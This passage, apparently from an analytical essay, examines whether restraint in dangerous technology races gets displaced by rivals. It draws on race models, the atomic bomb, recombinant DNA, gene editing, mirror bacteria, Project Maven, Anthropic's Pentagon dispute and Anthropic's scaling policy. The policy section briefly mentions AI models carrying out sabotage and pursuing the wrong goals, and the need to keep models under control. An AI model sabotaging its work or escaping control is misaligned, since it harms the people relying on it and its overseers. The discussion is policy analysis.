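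The model implies that withdrawing makes disaster less likely, contrary to the displacement argument. With two ignorant teams and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 25%. If one leaves, the other has nobody to beat, takes every precaution, and the risk falls to zero. If one of the five teams leaves, the risk falls from 70% to 62.5%. All the teams have the same motives and cut safety only to win, so a team that withdraws removes some of the pressure on the rest.

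Suppose instead that one team always works at a safety level of 0.5, with or without competition. If it is alone, the chance of disaster is 50%. Now add a completely careful team whose capability is drawn from the same range. The careless team wins about 78% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 39%. Against this rival, the careful team does some good by staying, but if it cuts its own safety to 0.5 to keep up, the risk returns to 50%.

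Whether withdrawal helps or hurts depends on whether the rival is careless because of the race or would be careless anyway. The argument for taking part holds only if the rival would still be dangerous without competition. People who defend it by pointing to competitive pressure are often describing a rival that is careless because of the race.

### How rivals respond

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which pairs of people played a game with two ways to develop a technology. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, and players did not know when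 it would end.

The planned comparison found no significant difference in unsafe moves between the groups with a 60% and a 90% maximum. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But a further analysis of 338 participants' decisions found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, though the evidence was weaker. These findings are exploratory, and in this game nobody could leave the race and setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. Still, they suggest that at least some carelessness is a response to a rival's behavior, so a careful actor may influence its rivals by being careful.

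An economic model of AI companies also supports the displacement argument, but only in part. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each laboratory gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, they get through this period in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way. Displacement is therefore partial, but most of the benefit of a common rule is lost.

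The rivals' response in Gan's model depends on how the prize works, and the numbers come from an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also finds that adding laboratories makes each of them race harder, but that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. This is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, while immediately sharing every discovery with that rival removes any gain from hurrying.

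Some models leave much less room for restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms all the players whoever causes it. A player therefore expects the same harm from a catastrophe whether it deploys first or is beaten, so the players race however large that harm is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster also hits every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, but a team that cuts its precautions makes disaster more likely if it wins, and this restrains it somewhat. The models differ in whether a player thinks its own restraint would reduce the danger or only change who causes it.

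The case for racing to build AI with general human-level abilities usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this assumption, arguing that racing raises the risks for both sides, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes the opponent more likely to race. If the last point is right, someone who races because they expect a rival to race is partly giving that rival a reason to race. The size of the winner's advantage also matters. In the two-country model, if losing a safe race is as good as winning it, neither side has any reason to give up safety for speed.

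### The employee whom a company can replace

Displacement can also happen inside a single company. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes developers who discover that their hiring software discriminates against minorities. Correcting it may make the product perform worse. If the developers object, their managers may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Society would do best if all developers refused such work, but each developer who refuses risks losing their job. Strümke and her co-authors call this a social dilemma and say that developers at conferences often ask them whether to take that risk.

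Strümke and her co-authors see the same dilemma among companies, where one that spends time on ethical analysis may fall behind those that don't. They acknowledge that ethical development is sometimes a commercial advantage, but think it is clearly a disadvantage in other cases. The four software developers in the card workshop feared falling behind in this way.

In the race model, each team chooses its own level of safety, but the developer who sees the discrimination has no authority to correct it. The developer's dilemma can also arise without a rival company, because a monopoly that cared mainly about profit could dismiss an employee who objected, and the employee would have nowhere else to go. Merging competitors would therefore reduce the danger in most versions of the race model but leave the developer worse off.

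The account depends on companies finding replacements easily. Yet Strümke and colleagues also mention a huge demand for AI development, and a shortage of skilled workers makes each refusal more effective. A company might replace one objector within a month but struggle to replace an entire team. Developers who refused together would therefore have more power than any of them has alone, provided each could count on the others.

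They propose making AI development a profession like medicine, with a binding code of conduct. A doctor can refuse to do something unethical by pointing to a code that all doctors share, and the employer is unlikely to find another doctor who will do it. They argue that if no company could find developers willing to do unethical work, the companies' own dilemma would disappear too.

This would change the supply of replacements, which is the right target if displacement is the problem. A written code alone is unlikely to be enough, since the ACM code made no significant difference to what developers said they would do. The code also has to cover everyone an employer could hire. An embryologist who refuses to implant an edited embryo can stop the procedure only if the other available embryologists would refuse too, including those in the country where the clinic could open next.

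## What happened when researchers and companies held back

Scientists and companies have several times declined to build something they thought dangerous, or stopped partway. Their experience is only a rough test of the claim that less scrupulous rivals displace those who wait, because nobody can know how a different decision in 1944, for example, would have turned out, and because the feared rival was sometimes very different from the real one.

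### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, saw that a bomb might follow and asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing measurements that would help German physicists build one. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, reporting in the spring of 1939 that each splitting nucleus releases several neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. That August, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

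Secrecy worked better the next year. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe made his own measurement in 1941, probably with impure graphite, and got a discouraging result. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which came from a single plant in Norway. Historians disagree about how much this set the project back.

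The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. In the earlier calculation, a bad rival's step was worth −50. If it were worth −1,000, which is not too low for a bomb in Hitler's hands, waiting would be the worse choice once the rival had about a 3% chance of acting first. The Allies could not have ruled out a 3% chance.

The German atomic bomb programme was far behind the American one. In 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and their physicists continued with a small reactor project that never achieved a sustained chain reaction. The American project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

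Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and did so on Christmas Eve. Almost everyone else stayed, and Rotblat recalled their reasons in a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some wanted to end the war with Japan first and argue about the bomb afterwards, and others feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

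His departure had no visible effect on the schedule. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, refused to work on the bomb at all, and that made no visible difference either. A project of this size could replace nearly any individual. The Americans tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The premise that a rival might get there first was therefore a good reason to start the work but a poor one to continue it. The people who relied on it had not agreed what evidence would make them stop, and only one of them is known to have left because of evidence against it.

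Building a technology to get ahead of one rival may help another build it sooner, as the project did for the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

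### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Several signatories were leaders in the field and were giving up their own next experiments. As far as anyone knows, the pause held worldwide.

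The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. For riskier experiments, the precautions included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976.

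The scientists at Asilomar mainly feared an accident that could happen in their own laboratories, not a less scrupulous competitor. The pause was also easy to keep, because everyone expected it to be short and there was almost no commercial money in the field. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, dates from 1976.

Competition tested the guidelines more severely than it had tested the pause. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene and used a carrier for the DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The Harvard group later took its work on the human gene to a high-security laboratory in England to meet the safety rules. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by making its DNA chemically,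 and in 1978 it and its academic partners were the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. The rules slowed some competitors, but researchers took them seriously enough that even the group that broke them felt obliged to start again.

Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but their government was meanwhile setting up a secret biological weapons programme that used the new genetic methods. The programme would have gone ahead even if Berg and his colleagues had never paused, and nothing they could have done at Stanford would have prevented it, so it was not a case of a less scrupulous rival taking the place of researchers who waited.

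### Heritable gene editing

The scientists who met at the 2015 summit on human gene editing called it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Laboratories in many countries could already edit embryos and fertility clinics could implant them, but hardly any tried to implant an edited one.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos in secret. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born the following year. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant he was trying to copy, and doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching a child. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined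 him three million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

This is a doubtful example of displacement, because no careful laboratory was about to make the same edit. An advocate of putting ethics first could argue that the pause would have worked if people had enforced it. Several scientists in the United States knew something of He Jiankui's plans and raised no public alarm. In support of going ahead, he cited a 2017 report by the US national academies that listed conditions under which trials might be acceptable. His experiment met few of those conditions, but someone eager to proceed could read the list as permission.

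In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on the clinical use of heritable genome editing. They proposed that governments allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, following public notice and debate. That June, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos. The Russian health ministry called such work premature, and Rebrikov reported no pregnancy.

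By 2025 the pressure was coming from investors. Preventive, one of the two companies Palmgren described, announced nearly $30 million in funding. The same year three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, and in 2026 Smith and Hunt asked for one at least as long. In the United States the main barrier is a clause that Congress first put in a spending law in 2015 and has to keep renewing. It keeps the drug regulator from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

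Ten years after the summit, the only children publicly known to have been born from edited embryos were the three from He Jiankui's project. Their births were a serious failure for the children, who will live with the results of his experiment, but the record counts against the premise that others will build the technology "anyway, and soon". Nearly everyone who could have used it waited, and for longer than many advocates of parallel work would have asked. This doesn't settle whether that restraint will last once companies with money to spend enter the field.

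### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Natural proteins are made from left-handed amino acids and natural DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread widely, with no obvious way to contain it.

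Some of the signatories had worked towards this goal themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who helped lead the appeal, had a grant to work towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group asked funders not to support work aimed at making mirror bacteria, but did not oppose research on single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

In the year after the appeal, no laboratory announced that it would build a mirror cell, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should be off limits. They disagreed partly about tools such as a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, which would help drug makers but also make a mirror cell easier to build.

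Restraint was unusually easy here for two reasons. The signatories thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need a large, costly effort, so nobody had to abandon an almost finished product. Mirror molecules made by other means could also serve most of the same uses, so a rival would gain little by building the bacterium. The case is encouraging but recent. As the component parts get cheaper, a small group might one day be able to do what only a large programme could attempt in 2024.

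This is also the clearest example of ethical work coming first. The scientists judged a technology that did not exist, mostly from what they already knew about immunity and ecology.

### Google and Project Maven

Companies that sell to a government face a different problem, because the government can buy from another supplier. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have AI pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. When employees found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive that Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms.

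Project Maven continued after Google left, and other contractors took over. The most prominent was Palantir, a data-analysis company whose leaders criticised Google for leaving. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which had grown from a tool for labelling video into a platform for combining intelligence and finding targets. Google was replaced almost completely, and Palantir had fewer objections to military work.

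The effect of Google's absence is harder to judge. If Google had stayed, it might have kept the software narrower, or its managers might have overruled the objectors as the contract grew. In early 2025 Google dropped its pledge about weapons and surveillance. The following year Reuters relayed a report that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Google's restraint lasted about seven years and came mainly from employees rather than managers.

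Maven's later suppliers included Anthropic, a company with strong scruples of its own. The Maven Smart System used its AI model, Claude, to sort and analyse information, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on BBC coverage.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had done more military work than its reputation for caution might suggest. It was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

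In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

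Hegseth was stating, as a buyer, the premise that a rival will do the work if one company refuses. Amodei evidently believed it too, because when he refused on 26 February, he offered to help move the work to another provider. He argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government may buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but thought current systems too unreliable to run them.

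Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military decisions. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. Anthropic could answer that any supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that the government remained free to buy elsewhere.

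On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement.

#### Was the replacement less scrupulous?

OpenAI says it was no less scrupulous than Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic's and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also claims it can enforce its limits better, because it runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety software and keeps staff with security clearance involved. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. The California court found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a supplier at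 least as careful, and the displacement did no harm.

The published wording gives reasons for doubt. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. It also says that a system confined to the cloud could not power such weapons.

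On 2 March OpenAI added a clause that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". It also ruled out deliberate tracking of Americans through commercially acquired data, which was close to Amodei's example. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because US agencies have long collected Americans' communications while targeting foreigners and called this incidental. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told the outlet that only publishing the whole contract could settle the matter, and OpenAI had released only parts. Some of the critics have interests of their own. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Brad Carson, whom it also quoted, co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

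Anthropic had objected to similar wording before the deadline. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the department's proposed compromise came with legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will". Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI got better terms or accepted terms that Anthropic thought worthless.

OpenAI was only one of the replacements. By May, eight companies, including Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That wording contains neither of Anthropic's limits, although individual contracts may. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals were soon calling small defence start-ups as well.

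#### How quickly the place was filled

The department signed a new supplier within hours but took months to replace Anthropic. It planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the department's chief technology officer said about 90% of the classified AI work had moved. The department had stopped using Claude by early October, missing its deadline because so many systems depended on it. A supplier this hard to replace has some bargaining power, but Anthropic did not have enough to keep its terms.

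The refusal may have had some good effects. It brought the two limits to public attention, and OpenAI tightened its wording three days after announcing its deal. Public criticism of OpenAI probably contributed to that change too, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the refusal. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

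The consequences for Anthropic went beyond losing one customer. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The displacement argument usually assumes that a company that steps aside only loses its place. When a government also punishes the company, the next supplier with doubts has more to lose by holding back.

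The courts have divided over whether it may do so. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". The majority ruled that the law covers anyone who might alter a product to deny its function, and that Anthropic can do this by training new versions of Claude. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

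Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the buyer partly determines how scrupulous the replacement can be. A presidential memo in June added to the pressure. According to Constantin, it requires suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. That could limit how freely OpenAI, or any other supplier, updates the safeguards it relies on.

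On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it would probably grant it. So Anthropic enters December 2026 with one designation struck down and the other in force, and its rivals are doing the Pentagon's classified work.

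### Why some refusals held

The six cases differ in ways that the earlier models would lead one to expect to matter.

| Case | Capable rivals | Cost of entry | Could others see a defection? | Professional norms against going ahead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A few states | Very high | Hardly, in wartime | Weak | Work continued without those who left |
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly low | Usually, on publication | Strong | The pause held for seven months |
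| Heritable editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Fairly low | Usually only after a birth | Strong, with laws in many countries | One known defector by 2025 |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | High | Probably, while it takes a large project | Strong so far | No announced attempt in the first year |
| Project Maven | Several companies | Low for a large technology company | Yes | Divided | Others took over |
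| Anthropic's limits | At least eight companies | Low for a company with a leading model | The deals, but not their full terms | Divided | Others took over within months |

The number of potential rivals does not reliably predict whether restraint will last. Restraint lasted in embryo editing but not in military AI, although far more people could edit an embryo than could supply the Pentagon with a leading AI model. High cost does not guarantee restraint either, since the atomic bomb was built because a government at war was willing to pay for it.

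Demand seems to matter more. The Pentagon wanted the product, had the money and could sign another supplier the same day. Before 2025 hardly anyone offered to pay for edited children, and nobody is known to have badly wanted a mirror bacterium. This is also why the arrival of funded companies is the most worrying recent development in gene editing.

The biologists also had the advantage that most of their field held back together. A scientist who broke the 1974 pause would have lost the respect of the people who reviewed papers and grants. Google and Anthropic acted alone, in an industry where competitors gained by not holding back. Professional norms have less influence on people who don't need the profession's approval, such as Soviet weapons scientists, or who expect to win it afterwards, as He Jiankui apparently did.

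Visibility helped only when it came early enough. Other biologists learned of the insulin group's breach while the group could still destroy the bacteria and start again, but the world learned about the edited twins after they were born.

These six cases don't show how often those who hold back are displaced. Restraint held, at least for a time, in three of them, but the cases were chosen because they are famous, and a technology that everyone quietly dropped seldom becomes famous. Two of the six also involve the same buyer. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every occasion on which someone held back, without first looking at what followed, and decide in advance how long to watch. The length matters because a researcher who stopped watching in October 2018 would have recorded heritable editing as a case in which everyone had held back.

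## Taking part in order to be careful

Most of these cases concern people who held back. According to the displacement argument, a scrupulous actor should instead help build the technology, because builders have more influence than bystanders (the influence premise) and because that actor will stay scrupulous and improve the outcome (the improvement premise).

People have started at least two leading AI companies partly for this reason. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which they meant to be even more careful.

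Anthropic is the clearest example because it has put its reasoning in writing and revised it in public. It is also an interested party, since it sells AI, its shares began trading in November 2026, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit. So its claims to have improved the industry need support from people with less to gain.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei therefore rejects the comparison with rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. Applying the improvement premise to one company, Anthropic, Amodei expected that by being careful it would reduce the risk from its own models and from everyone else's, making the world safer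 than if it did not exist.

Amodei calls the effect on other companies the "race to the top", in which one developer's good practices push its rivals to match them. Rivals can copy safety techniques once somebody publishes them. Good practices also attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to adopt the same practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

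This is plausible where skilled people are scarce, but the evidence is Amodei's own account, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but objects that applicants who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which would mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

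Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. For Mowshowitz, this weakens the case for leading. If a company in second place can already raise its rivals' standards, moving into first gives it some extra influence but also speeds up the race.

### A pledge to pause

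Anthropic's main attempt to start a race to the top was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes Anthropic's description of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under that commitment, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

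The pledge had an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, made the clause much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

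### What the policy achieved

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it reported that the policy had led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models, and it considered the burden reasonable.

OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In their assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks. They also say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

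This is good evidence for the influence premise, but Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. It supplied the first working example of a safety policy, while much of the thinking behind such policies came from ARC Evals, an independent evaluator now called METR. The British government added pressure by asking leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. The pseudonymous *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's approach "deeply flawed" but grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That concession is better evidence than the company's own claim because it comes from a critic.

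Anthropic also reported failures. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, and the results did not show clearly whether the models were dangerous. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments also moved slowly. Some of the safeguards the company expected to need later were more than any single developer could achieve. The research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

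### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on 24 February, removed the pledge. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The displacement argument, which in 2021 justified entering the race, now justifies staying in it on easier terms. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast.

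Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, if the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. This gave the company an incentive not to make that declaration.

On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one. However, it had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by such models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it did.

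The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| When AI systems could… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong case that neither users nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
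| replace the rare experts needed for new types of such weapon | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
| carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong case that they will not do so |
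| dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, record all critical development work and test its models' behaviour systematically | Make a strong case that outsiders, employees (including the chief executive) and the models themselves are all under control |

Anthropic's own plans are mostly activities, whereas the recommendations are for results that a developer would have to demonstrate. Anthropic expects to meet some of the recommendations but does not guarantee any.

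Anthropic also makes two promises to delay, both of which depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong safety case. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their standard before going ahead. Neither promise covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation the displacement argument is about and may also be the most likely one. Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" in an essay covered by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

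Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the newest. None of the revisions since February restored the pledge. In early April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but did not commit to doing so. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped guaranteeing unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200 employees, explaining that a growing company has to restrict its most sensitive information.

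### Was the new policy more honest or just weaker?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came round to it. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning, and might have moved governments to act. Admitting to high risk in a report while carrying on will not have the same effect. They also fear that rivals who modelled their policies on Anthropic's will now weaken them. That would reverse the race to the top, because rivals can copy a company's concessions as well as its safeguards.

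In the policy's favour, they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise that nobody will follow. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much danger its models added. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It also began to publish risk reports that cover models it uses only internally and explain why it is going ahead. No other leading developer did this in a structured way.

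They add that they had never thought a pause likely. That makes the change a smaller loss, but it also means that the pledge had offered less protection than many people believed. Anthropic had not corrected that belief and could benefit from it for more than two years.

Williams and Freund also complain that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. The company has since let outsiders check some of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research.

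That threshold is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly part of the cause. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

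Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards, unless it used the escape clause. Now it carries out the plans in the last row of the table instead. The company admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. A promise to act at a threshold is much weaker if the company may recognise the threshold late.

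Outsiders still cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its overall conclusions freely. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

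### The arithmetic of joining

A careful company can be sincere and still make disaster more likely by taking part. Suppose it stays out, and a rival builds the technology with probability *r*. If the rival builds it, the risk of disaster is 20%, so the overall risk is 20% × *r*.

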